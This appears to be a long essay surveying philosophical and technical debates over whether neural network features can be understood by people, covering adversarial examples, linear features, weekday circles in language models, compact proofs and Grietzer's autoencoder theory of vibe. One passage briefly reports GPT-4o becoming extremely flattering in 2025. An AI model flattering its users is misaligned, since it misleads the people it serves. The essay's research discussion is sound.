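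Network dissection takes the region of an image that strongly activates a neuron and compares it with regions already labelled with concepts such as "airplane". The best match becomes the neuron's label. If the labels don't include the right concept, the method cannot find it and may assign a similar one instead. Räz likens this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument: the best of several hypotheses may still be false, because the true one may not be among them.

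One could drop the fixed labels and let people look at the regions themselves. Räz objects that what they see can fit several meanings, a problem the philosopher W. V. Quine raised about translation. Where a person sees an airplane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and the two descriptions will agree on most photographs of airfields. In another method, testing with concept activation vectors, the user supplies examples of a concept and random counterexamples, and a linear classifier finds the direction that best separates their activations. This method can test for any concept, but only if somebody thinks of the concept first.

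Räz concludes only that these methods are unreliable. He acknowledges that some of what a network represents may be incomprehensible to people, but sets that possibility aside. He recommends combining methods that have different weaknesses, since agreement between them is then harder to explain away, and testing them on artificial datasets with labels for intermediate concepts (body parts, textures) as well as the final classes.

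The selection argument correctly rejects the inference from a list of familiar features to the conclusion that a network has only familiar ones. But it provides no evidence that unfamiliar ones exist, and the bias is less complete than Pierucci and colleagues suggest. Researchers weren't looking for high-low frequency detectors, yet they found them and could interpret them. Results like the 193 unmatched channels in VGG point the other way. A count of the features that strongly affect a network's output and have resisted every serious attempt to label them would be more informative than either kind of example.

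### Patterns that people cannot see

The best-known evidence that networks use something people can't perceive comes from image classifiers' errors on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes the most famous one, a photograph of a panda that a classifier labelled a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence after a change too small for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations can contain real statistical evidence for the wrong class, whereas the usual view had been that such errors came from quirks of the training set.

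"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image. With two classes, the correct label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) over the images x is above zero, and so helps predict the label. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every image. Ears are a robust feature of cats, because no invisible change will remove them. A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary photographs, but an adversary can reverse it with changes no one can see.

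To find out whether such patterns help with ordinary photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrong to people:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled photographs.
2. They took each training photograph, say of a dog, picked a target class, say "cat", and altered the pixels very slightly so as to make the classifier answer "cat".
3. They labelled the altered picture "cat", although it still looked like a dog.
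4. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

If the alterations were meaningless, the new classifier should have learned nothing useful. In one version of the experiment, the target class was random, so a picture's visible content had almost no connection with its label. In a second version, the target class followed a fixed rule, so that all the dogs were labeled "cats", for example. The second version is the harder test, because a classifier that learned from the visible ears and snouts would call ordinary dogs cats.

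| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time. The new classifiers did far better, even though a person would consider all their training pictures mislabelled. Ilyas and colleagues mention that another researcher, Gabriel Goh, traced a small part of the accuracy in the random version to visible features that had leaked into the alterations. Such leakage can't easily explain the accuracy in the fixed-rule version, where the visible features point to the wrong answer.

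They concluded that as long as networks rely on such patterns, no explanation of a network can be both faithful to it and meaningful to people. If this were right in general, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism would already be false for ordinary image classifiers.

### Signal, artefact or interference

The experiment shows that the patterns predict labels. Researchers had been arguing over whether the patterns were signal or noise, and Buckner adds a third possibility, the artefact, which is a by-product of the processing that can still be useful for prediction. For example, a lens flare in a photograph carries information about where the light came from, but its shape depends on the lens. During a stay in Germany, Buckner had visual migraines only when he cycled through one forest, where sunlight flickered between the trees. The jagged pattern in his vision was therefore a perfect sign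 that he was in that forest, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found might be like this, or they might be like the colours in some birds' plumage, which are obvious to birds with a fourth type of colour receptor but invisible to most people. Buckner leaves open which of the patterns are artefacts, but he thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss them merely because people can't see them. His argument draws on a puzzle from Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations alone give no reason to expect later emeralds to be green rather than blue. Quine's answer was that people evolved to notice the categories that had been useful to their ancestors. That is some reason to trust human categories for fruit and predators, but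 a poor reason to think they are the best available for predicting how proteins fold.

Buckner suggests ways to tell the cases apart, such as checking whether a pattern turns up under quite different methods of learning, since an artefact of one method should not. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran something close to this check in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. Following Ilyas and colleagues' procedure, they made one set of images with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set in several ways, some without labels, and measured how well a simple classifier could sort images using the networks' activations. On the Tiny-ImageNet image collection, a network trained with labels on the non-robust images reached about 65 per cent of the accuracy it reached when trained on natural images. A diffusion model, which learns by removing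 noise from images, reached only 14 per cent. With the robust images, the two figures were 88 and 86 per cent.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This counts against the idea that these patterns are deep facts about dogs and cats that only machines can perceive. The result is not conclusive, because the images came from networks trained with labels, and networks trained in other ways may use invisible patterns of their own. Even if the features are shortcuts, the network still represents and uses them, so a full explanation of the network has to include them.

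Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer another explanation, which requires no hidden features. They attribute at least part of the effect to interference between overlapping features. In the example of three arrows in a plane, adding features 2 and 3 at a strength of 0.3 each lowers the reading on feature 1 from 1 to 0.7. In a large layer, many small changes can add up. If a hundred features each overlap a given one by 0.1, raising all of them by 0.05 shifts its reading by 0.5. The alteration looks like static to a person because it combines small amounts of many features. On this account, Ilyas and colleagues' second classifier could learn from the altered pictures because the static was a mixture of ordinary, useful features, some of which might be quite intelligible individually.

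*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with the visible ones. Other work treats non-robust features as separate. Training a network on adversarial examples makes it harder to fool and also reduces superposition. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), this happens because the network drops its non-robust features and has fewer left to store. On artificial data, where the experimenters knew which features were non-robust, the network dropped exactly those. There may also be more than one kind of adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that exploit predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

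So the 2019 experiment remains good evidence that networks can classify by patterns people don't notice, but much weaker evidence that they learn concepts people couldn't grasp. Being unable to see a pattern is a limit of eyesight, which people can get around with instruments, as they do to detect X-rays.

### Proxies for concepts

The philosopher Florian Boge doubts that networks have any concepts, including alien ones. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024), he requires a concept to be fairly stable, open to revision and connected to other meaningful concepts. He thinks networks instead develop functional concept proxies, internal structures that play the same causal role as a concept in some tasks but not in others. Adversarial examples expose the difference. If a fugitive got past a police officer by putting on a little make-up, Boge says, it would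 be contrived to explain this by crediting the officer with alien concepts.

Scientists may still not understand what a proxy tracks, and on this point Boge's view is close to that of Pierucci and colleagues. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from his trainer. Engineers use his name for networks that succeed by relying on accidental patterns in their data. Boge worries about the reverse case, an "actually smart Hans", which succeeds because it tracks something real that no scientist has a concept for.

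His most telling example is SciNet, a network that physicists trained to predict where a pendulum would be from its earlier positions. All the information had to pass through three neurons. After training, one neuron tracked the pendulum's damping constant, another tracked its spring constant, and the third was barely active. Physicists use the same two quantities, though nobody had supplied them to the network. But the physicists recognised them only because they already knew what to plot the activations against. If the network had learned from a system that nobody understood, the physicists would have had two useful numbers without knowing what they measured.

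This is a more convincing picture of a xeno-representation than anything based on invisible pixels, because it is stable, would pass tests of cause and effect, and concerns the world. Boge thinks the lack of real concepts makes matters worse, since a machine that had them could at least try to teach people. Still, his example gives no reason to think the gap is permanent. Physicists had to invent the concept of a damping constant, and it is now in textbooks.

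### Davidson's objection

Suppose that someone did claim to have found a feature with a meaning that people can't grasp. In 1974 the philosopher Donald Davidson, in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that a claim of this sort makes no sense. His target was the idea that different cultures or periods might organise the world by concepts so different that neither could understand the other. He took having a conceptual scheme to go with having a language, so that two schemes would differ only if their languages resisted translation. Wrisley (2011), in *Davidson on the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, sets out the argument in numbered steps, of which the core is this:

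- Complete failure of translation. An alien scheme is supposed to fit the world. To say that it fits is only to say that it is true. But Davidson holds that nobody has a grasp of what it would be for a language to be true quite apart from being able to translate it.
- Partial failure. To interpret strangers at all, one has to assume that they are mostly right about the things around them. If some of their sentences still make no sense, one can put this down to different concepts or to different beliefs, and nothing decides between the two.

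If interpretation succeeds, there is no need to speak of two schemes, and if it fails, there are no grounds for doing so. This dilemma is a problem for the claim that some features match no human concept. If people can interpret a feature, it belongs in H. If they can't, it is unclear what justifies saying that the feature means something, rather than just that it does something.

The best reply is that Davidson's interpreter has only speech and behaviour to go on, whereas a researcher can look inside a network. If a structure is active on the same inputs week after week, and changing it alters the output in the same specific way each time, the researcher has good grounds for saying that the network draws a distinction there, without having to translate it. This is a good answer to the charge that there is nothing to talk about, but it gives less support to the claim about meaning. Such tests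 show which inputs go together, and they establish what Williams and colleagues, borrowing from philosophy of mind, call a vehicle and its causal role. Pierucci and colleagues go further when they write of "dimensions of meaning unavailable to humans". To support that claim, they would need an account of what gives a feature its content when no interpreter can state it, and they don't have one.

Aune (1987) also observed that Davidson's argument is persuasive partly because nobody had said clearly what a conceptual scheme is. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that alternative schemes may exist even if every language can be translated, and that Davidson equivocates when he infers otherwise. Pierucci and colleagues give a small example that fits this objection. Russian requires its speakers to distinguish lighter blue (*goluboy*) from darker blue (*siniy*), while English has one basic word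 for both, yet an English speaker needs only a short phrase to follow the Russian division.

Many odd features of networks may turn out to be like the Russian categories of blue, unfamiliar in everyday English but learnable with some effort. People can also learn a category from examples without being able to define it, as wine tasters do. If people could learn to sort new inputs the way a feature does, it would be hard to argue that they lacked the concept, even if they couldn't describe it. The strong claim of Pierucci and colleagues would therefore require a feature that people could neither label nor learn in this way, and researchers have only begun to try teaching people concepts taken from machines.

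## The case that a network has no list of features, or one too long to grasp

Pierucci and colleagues assume that a network has a definite set of features and ask whether people can understand all of them. Other critics doubt that the set exists, or accept that it exists but argue that nobody could grasp it. Both objections cast doubt on the hope that listing all of a network's features would fully explain it.

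### The strong feature hypothesis

That hope depends on two assumptions, which together make up the strong feature hypothesis:

1. Everything a network represents is a linear feature, meaning a direction in activation space.
2. Each direction has one meaning, which a person could state without describing the rest of the network.

If both are true, anyone with the catalogue could rewrite an activation vector as a sum of known directions with nothing left over, then replace each direction with its meaning. The vector would become a list of statements, such as "Arabic text, strongly" and "a question, weakly". The weights would give the rules by which one layer's list produces the next. Someone worried about dangerous behaviour could check every entry in the catalogue, a strategy raised by Elhage and colleagues and by Olah.

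There is evidence that many features are directions, but not that all of them are. The assumption that features are directions can also fail separately from the assumption that people can interpret them. A network might consist entirely of directions that nobody can interpret, or of parts that people can understand but that aren't directions.

It is unclear what counts as a single meaning. "Dog" could be one concept or a bundle of breeds, and a sparse autoencoder can't determine which. Suppose a network represents an object's colour by one of four directions and its shape by one of five, all at right angles. It has nine features, and a red square is the sum of two of them. An autoencoder with separate entries for "red" and "square" represents a red square with two activations of 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. If it has room for an entry midway between the two directions, it needs only one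 activation, of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours a dictionary of all twenty combinations over the nine features the network uses. At the extreme, a dictionary with one entry for every training example would reconstruct them all without explaining anything about the network.

Some directions may also have no meaning in isolation, like a loop counter, which tracks how many times a program has repeated a step. Only someone who knows the program can say what the counter is for.

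### Acting on what nothing represents

A network could also act on something that no part of it represents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representation, in which an identifiable part of a system stands for something, from tacit representation, in which the system is disposed to behave suitably. Some knowledge has to be tacit. If a chess player could move a knight only by consulting an inner statement of the rule, something in the player would have to know how to apply that statement, and a second statement explaining how to apply the first would raise the same problem.

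A very small network can steer towards a goal without having a feature that represents it. One example is a vehicle with two light sensors and two wheels, in which each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, and more light makes that wheel turn faster. If a lamp is on the left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel speeds up, and the vehicle turns left towards the lamp. It keeps correcting its course if someone moves the lamp. A complete catalogue of its features would list only brightness on the left and brightness on the right, with no entry for "reach the lamp".

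If a language model pursued a goal in this way, its catalogue would contain no feature that stands for the goal. This is a serious problem for the plan of checking entries one at a time, but less of a problem for interpretability in general, because the vehicle is easy to understand once one looks at its wiring and surroundings as well as its features. Olah and colleagues always wanted to study circuits too. The argument also shows only that tacit goals are possible, not how much of a large network's behaviour depends on them.

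### Telling missing features from unintelligible ones

If researchers find a direction that affects the output but that nobody can label, it may be a feature whose meaning people can't grasp. Or the network may not compute with directions at all, and this one may be an arbitrary slice through some other structure. People who have debated the hypothesis disagree about whether any experiment could distinguish these cases, even in principle.

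Such an experiment would have to start from a definition of "feature" that doesn't mention human understanding. If directions are the units, an experimenter should be able to change one and alter only its own part of the computation. Training a wide enough dictionary should also produce the same entries each time, which sparse autoencoders so far fail to do reliably. Directions that passed both tests but never received a label would be unintelligible features. A structure that clearly has a job in the network, but stops making sense when an analyst splits it into separate directions, would be evidence against the first assumption, and the best-known candidate for such a structure is perfectly intelligible.

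### Weekdays on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B store the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months likewise. Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day k at the angle 2πk/7, which is about 51 degrees per day. Its position is then

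d(k) = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

| Day | k | Angle | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 3 | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 4 | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 5 | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 6 | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Moving forward m days means rotating the point by θ = 2πm/7. Rotation turns a point (x, y) into (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ), so by the addition formulas for sine and cosine, d(k) becomes d(k + m). For example, Friday is at about 205.7 degrees, and four days add another 205.7. The total, 411.4 degrees, is one full turn plus 51.4, which is Tuesday, so the rotation handles the start of a new week without a separate rule.

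A single direction cannot do this. Along the horizontal direction, Tuesday and Sunday have the same reading. A direction tilted by 10 degrees gives each day its own reading, but the order from highest to lowest is Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday, and the reading changes by a different amount with each step to the next day. No other arrangement on a line would work either. A linear rule for "next day" multiplies the reading by some number a and adds some number b. Seven steps must return every day to its starting point, so a⁷ = 1, and the only real solution is a = 1. Then 7b = 0, so b = 0, and the rule leaves every day where it was.

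Under the definition used by Engels and colleagues, the weekday circle is a single feature rather than a horizontal one and a vertical one. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or never active together, like two breeds of dog. The circle's coordinates are neither. For example, a horizontal reading of −0.90 leaves only two possible vertical readings.

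A sparse autoencoder obscures this structure. Two entries could describe the circle, but both would usually have to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn many entries that point to different places on the circle, and in a list these look like separate features. Engels and colleagues found the circles only by grouping entries with similar directions and plotting each group.

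To test whether the models use the circle, the researchers asked them questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the point for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole vector with one from a question about the other day. Phrases like "very late on Monday" also fell between Monday and Tuesday, which is hard to explain if the model has seven unconnected labels.

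Small networks trained only on this kind of arithmetic compute with circles, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition instead of rotating the point. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they transplanted part of the activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Transplants in the other direction made it output 14, or sometimes 114. They traced the addition largely to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons. Switching these off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent.

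The two results are compatible. The circle encodes which day or month the question mentions, so moving the point changes the answer, but Llama-3.1-8B computes the sum elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues studied only that model, so others may differ. The sum is a real example of a variable like the loop counter. For "twenty months after October" it is 30, a number that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Even when the model named the wrong month, transplants showed that it had the right sum 63 per cent of the time. The model represents the sum on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so the sum isn't a single direction either. For example, 14 has the same position as 4 on the circle with period 10.

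### What it costs to widen the notion of a feature

A defender of features can allow them to have more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues propose that an activation vector is a sum of many sparse features, each in its own low-dimensional space, nearly at right angles to the others. The weekday circle is then a single two-dimensional feature. This keeps most of the original picture, including superposition, and seems the right response to the evidence.

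Allowing features to have any shape and any number of dimensions makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because the whole activation space could then count as one large feature. Only the requirement that features be irreducible prevents this, and real activations rarely meet it exactly. Engels and colleagues therefore measure degrees of reducibility, which they admit may be subjective. Their measures also depend only on how the activations are distributed, not on what the network does with them.

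The number of such features is also unclear. The circles for days, months and years ranked among the top 30 of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, but Engels and colleagues could interpret few of the other high-ranking groups. They don't know whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether their method misses them.

Readers would also learn less from a catalogue of shapes than the strong hypothesis implied. The entry for "day of the week" would need a map showing which point is which day, and even the map would not show that Llama adds in base 10. The circle refutes the assumption that every feature is a single direction, so an explanation has to include more than that assumption suggested. It leaves open whether networks have definite parts.

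### The complexity argument

Some critics think the main problem is how much there is to understand. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that researchers want an account of a huge model that is both detailed and short enough for a person to work with, and that these aims are incompatible. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up about a kilobyte, a billionth of a terabyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they say, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model.

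A summary can capture the main patterns, but Hendrycks and Hiscott think it will lose the rare cases where no simple rule gives the right answer. Much of a model's size exists to handle those cases, and they are often the dangerous ones. People have the same difficulty explaining their own choices. A driver often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences affected the choice. Hendrycks and Hiscott would therefore study models as meteorologists study weather, starting from large-scale patterns instead of single molecules. They recommend representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped develop, which looks for meaning in patterns across many neurons and uses those patterns to change behaviour.

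They also point to the field's record. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months tracing one ability in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and the neurons they identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025 the company gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

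The argument about compression is right about explanations that reproduce everything a model does. Such an explanation is itself a program for doing the same thing, so it can't be much shorter than the smallest such program. But people can understand how something is organised without knowing all its contents. "Names in alphabetical order, each followed by a number" explains a telephone directory of any length and lets a reader use it, though it can't reveal that one of the numbers is wrong. The argument is therefore compatible with understanding how a model works in general, but it gives good reason to doubt that such understanding could rule out every dangerous exception.

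*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and suggests that an advanced AI interacting with its surroundings may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation can predict its behaviour faster than running it. Even if that is true of its behaviour in full detail, narrower questions can be answered without running it. For example, someone reading a chess program's code can establish that it never makes an illegal move, even though nobody can predict its whole game without playing it out.

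Christopher Potts, a researcher at Stanford, collected and answered objections like these in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). One objection is that faithful explanations must grow too complex to use. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. Potts grants that current methods may be inadequate, and treats the objection as a reason to look for better ones.

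This is more encouragement than refutation. Researchers can record every activation and repeat any experiment exactly, advantages that biologists lack, but that doesn't show that their explanations will be short. Potts's stronger argument is the field's record, which counts against the claim that the work has produced nothing. Induction heads, a circuit that continues repeated patterns in text, inspired improvements to another type of language model, and a close study of how transformers encode word order helped them to handle much longer texts.

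But Potts largely agrees with the critics on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and the company corrected it through further training and new instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or fix the problem. Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing of behaviour in the near term and pursue interpretability for the long term.

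### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Both sides of this dispute speak of understanding without measuring it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure. Running a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but this takes a great deal of computation and no understanding. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with less computation. An explanation is good to the extent that it yields a short proof and a tight bound, meaning a guaranteed accuracy close to the real one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound as measures of two virtues of any explanation, simplicity and accuracy.

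Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network weights a number about 3.4 times as heavily as the number one below it, then copies the number with the most weight. In the list 5, 60, 12, 58, the 60 receives nearly 12 times the weight of the 58. There are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 17 million.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
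|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the network's division into separate paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of how it weighs and copies | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks' real accuracy is the same in every row. The second proof uses a mathematical property of this kind of network to check only simplified lists, which have at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). If the network is right on all the simplified lists that can stand in for a given list, it is right on that list too. The third proof saves more work by ignoring small parts of the network that the explanation leaves out, but this weakens the guarantee.

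The guarantee weakens because a proof has to cover the worst case for whatever it leaves unexplained. Suppose the explained part of a network gives the right answer a lead of 5 points over its nearest rival. If the unexplained part can shift each score by at most 1 point, the lead is at least 3 and the answer is certain. If we can only prove that the shift is at most 3 points, the lead might be −1 and the proof guarantees nothing, even if the real shift is always tiny. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a one-layer network, when they simplified several of the matrices it multiplies together. Each simplification caused a small error, but the worst possible combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, which would be a precise version of the complexity argument.

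The method has since exposed weak explanations that other tests missed. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had published two accounts of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues turned one of them into a proof, which guaranteed an accuracy of 0 per cent for every network. Their own account guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to run every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the 100, and on inspection they found that many of those networks worked differently from the account. Experiments that intervened on activations had missed the problem with the earlier account, giving similar results even on a network that it could not possibly describe. A failed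 proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, though, since the fault may lie in how someone turned the explanation into a proof.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the method to small networks that add numbers on a circle. These networks average the positions of the two numbers to get a point halfway between their angles, then double that point's angle to get the sum. Earlier researchers had confirmed the doubling only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues showed that the neurons approximate an integral, each contributing the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. This let them bound the error without trying every input.

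People had to write all these proofs by hand, but *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to build one from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. For a small language model that writes children's stories, the method does not yet guarantee anything about the model as a whole, because the proof treats features one at a time and the strongest feature at a neuron supplies, on average, only 30 per cent of the total input from features. Much of the computation therefore depends on how features combine, which no list of separate features records. A crosscoder trained to reduce these interactions retained about 60 per cent of one layer's performance when only the strongest feature was kept at each neuron, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder.

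The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has moved from worst-case proofs to estimates. Its paper *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling does. Sampling means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results, which requires no understanding of the network. *Low probability estimation* describes the conjecture behind this goal, that for anything sampling can estimate, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can do at least as well. The conjecture could be true even if no person could follow the algorithms that succeed.

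Early results suggest that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates of the average output of a network with wide layers that are more accurate than sampling and don't require running the network. But those networks have random weights, so they have learned nothing that needs explaining. Trained networks are much harder. The Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small ones, and its makers say that matching sampling on one with 432 weights would be a major breakthrough. At four bytes per weight, that network takes up less than two kilobytes, about as much as two of the paragraphs Hendrycks and Hiscott had in mind.

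## The case for and against treating a feature space as a worldview

Even if a network's features can't be written as a readable list, a person might still hope to understand its feature space as a whole. The literary scholar Peli Grietzer offered a way of thinking about this in "A Theory of Vibe" (2017). His main subject is literature, and he uses a kind of neural network as a model to explain how the people, places and events in a book can convey an outlook that the book never states.

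That network is an autoencoder. Like the sparse autoencoders described earlier, it learns to reproduce its inputs, but it has to pass them through a short code instead of a long and mostly empty one. The Liberated Mathematician's *Peli’s Vibes part 2*, a mathematician's guide to the theory, sets out the parts:

- The feature function, or encoder, f turns an input x into a short list of numbers, f(x).
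- The decoder g turns such a list back into an object of the same kind as the inputs.
- The projection p applies the two in turn, so p(x) = g(f(x)). It replaces each input with the network's copy of it.
- The canon is the set of inputs that come through unchanged, those for which p(x) = x.

Each number in the code scores the object in one respect. Grietzer compares the features to a fixed list of predicates, each scored from 0 ("not at all") to 9 ("extremely"). In The Liberated Mathematician's example, the code (0, 4.5, 9) could mean not at all red, neutral in brightness and extremely goth.

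The code can hold only a few such respects, so training favours the ones that matter most for the objects in the training set, and other differences between objects are lost. In a later interview, which the critic Nora Khan quotes in *The Research Partner*, Grietzer called a vibe "a logically interdependent triplet" of a worldview, a way of making likenesses and a canon of privileged objects. These correspond to the encoder, the projection and the canon of a trained autoencoder.

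### A worldview on a line

A very small autoencoder illustrates what he means. Suppose each input is a pair (x, y), the lengths of a coat's left and right sleeves. Every coat in the training set has matching sleeves, so the data lie on the line y = x and one feature is enough to describe each coat. The encoder takes the average, f(x, y) = (x + y)/2, and the decoder assigns that length to both sleeves, g(t) = (t, t).

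| Input | Code | Copy | Distance from input to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 | (2, 2) | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 2 | (2, 2) | 1.41 |
| (1, 3) | 2 | (2, 2) | 1.41 |
| (4, 2) | 3 | (3, 3) | 1.41 |

An input comes through unchanged only if x and y both equal their average, so the canon is the whole line x = y. The step from (3, 1) to (2, 2) is at right angles to that line, so the projection sends each lopsided coat to the nearest matched one.

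The network also has its own standard of similarity. As pairs of numbers, (3, 1) is twice as far from (1, 3) as from (4, 2), but the network gives (3, 1) and (1, 3) the same code and (4, 2) a different one. It distinguishes coats by size and cannot represent lopsidedness.

Grietzer speaks of a worldview because the compression determines which things are alike, and which the network can represent completely or only approximate. He describes the error in a copy as the part of reality that exceeds the system. In a note, he cites the philosopher Adrian Piper, who analysed xenophobia as one case of a general tendency to resist data that don't fit a conceptual scheme. The comparison is only partly apt. With its weights fixed, the network turns every lopsided coat into a matched one, but further training on lopsided coats would readily change it.

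The canon can also convey this outlook without stating it. Someone who sees coats of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (5, 5) side by side can pick up the rule "y = x" without seeing it written down. Grietzer thinks that works of art communicate in a similar way. Everything in Kafka's fiction follows the same rules of construction, and a reader who has absorbed them begins to notice something Kafkaesque in a visit to the bank, a break-up or a police interrogation. The pattern is easier to learn from the fiction, which follows it strictly, than from real events, which follow it only loosely.

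Grietzer uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description that fully specifies something, to explain why a collection can reveal what a single object can't. Suppose one sleeve length takes 8 bits to write down and the rule "both sleeves are equal" takes 80. Five coats take 80 bits if we list every sleeve, but 120 if we state the rule first and give one length per coat. A hundred coats take 1,600 bits without the rule and 880 with it. The objects in a canon may each be complicated, but together they have a short description, and Grietzer takes this to be close to what people sense as a style.

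Grietzer has continued to revise the theory. His Harvard dissertation, *Ambient Meaning* (2018), presents it as a mathematical interpretation of the Romantic idea that literature can communicate an understanding of the world too complex to put into words. His 2023 essay *Why Poetry Is a Variety of Mathematical Experience*, excerpted by RealClearBooks, argues that a mathematical view of pattern and mind makes this idea "literally plausible". New Models' announcement of its 2026 podcast episode *Scholar Peli Grietzer updates his 2017 "Theory of Vibe"* describes vibes as empirical objects in mathematical space.

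Grietzer (2024) went further in the abstract of a talk, *Feelings of Structure in Life, Art, and Neural Nets*, and proposed that the vibe of a work can model the "causal-material structure of a lifeworld". The autoencoder doesn't support the causal part of this, because a canon may reflect a causal structure without identifying which one. For example, the tailor might cut the right sleeve to match the left, the left to match the right, or both to match the customer's arms. All three produce the same line, but they differ in what happens to the right sleeve if the tailor shortens the left.

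### Remixing the features

The coats example shows that we can't tell what a trained autoencoder's features are from its canon. This conflicts with Grietzer's view that the autoencoder and its canon are effectively equivalent, because each is easy to compute from the other, and that a small sample of the canon is enough to replicate the network.

Take any invertible rule h, apply it to the code, and have the decoder undo it. The new encoder is h(f(x)), and the new decoder turns a code s into g(h⁻¹(s)). For any input x, the copy is then

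g(h⁻¹(h(f(x)))) = g(f(x)) = p(x),

which is the same copy as before. The projection and the canon have not changed at all. For example, let h cube the code. The coat (3, 1) now gets the code 8, the decoder takes the cube root, and the copy is still (2, 2). But the coats (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), which used to have the evenly spaced codes 1, 2 and 3, now have the codes 1, 8 and 27.

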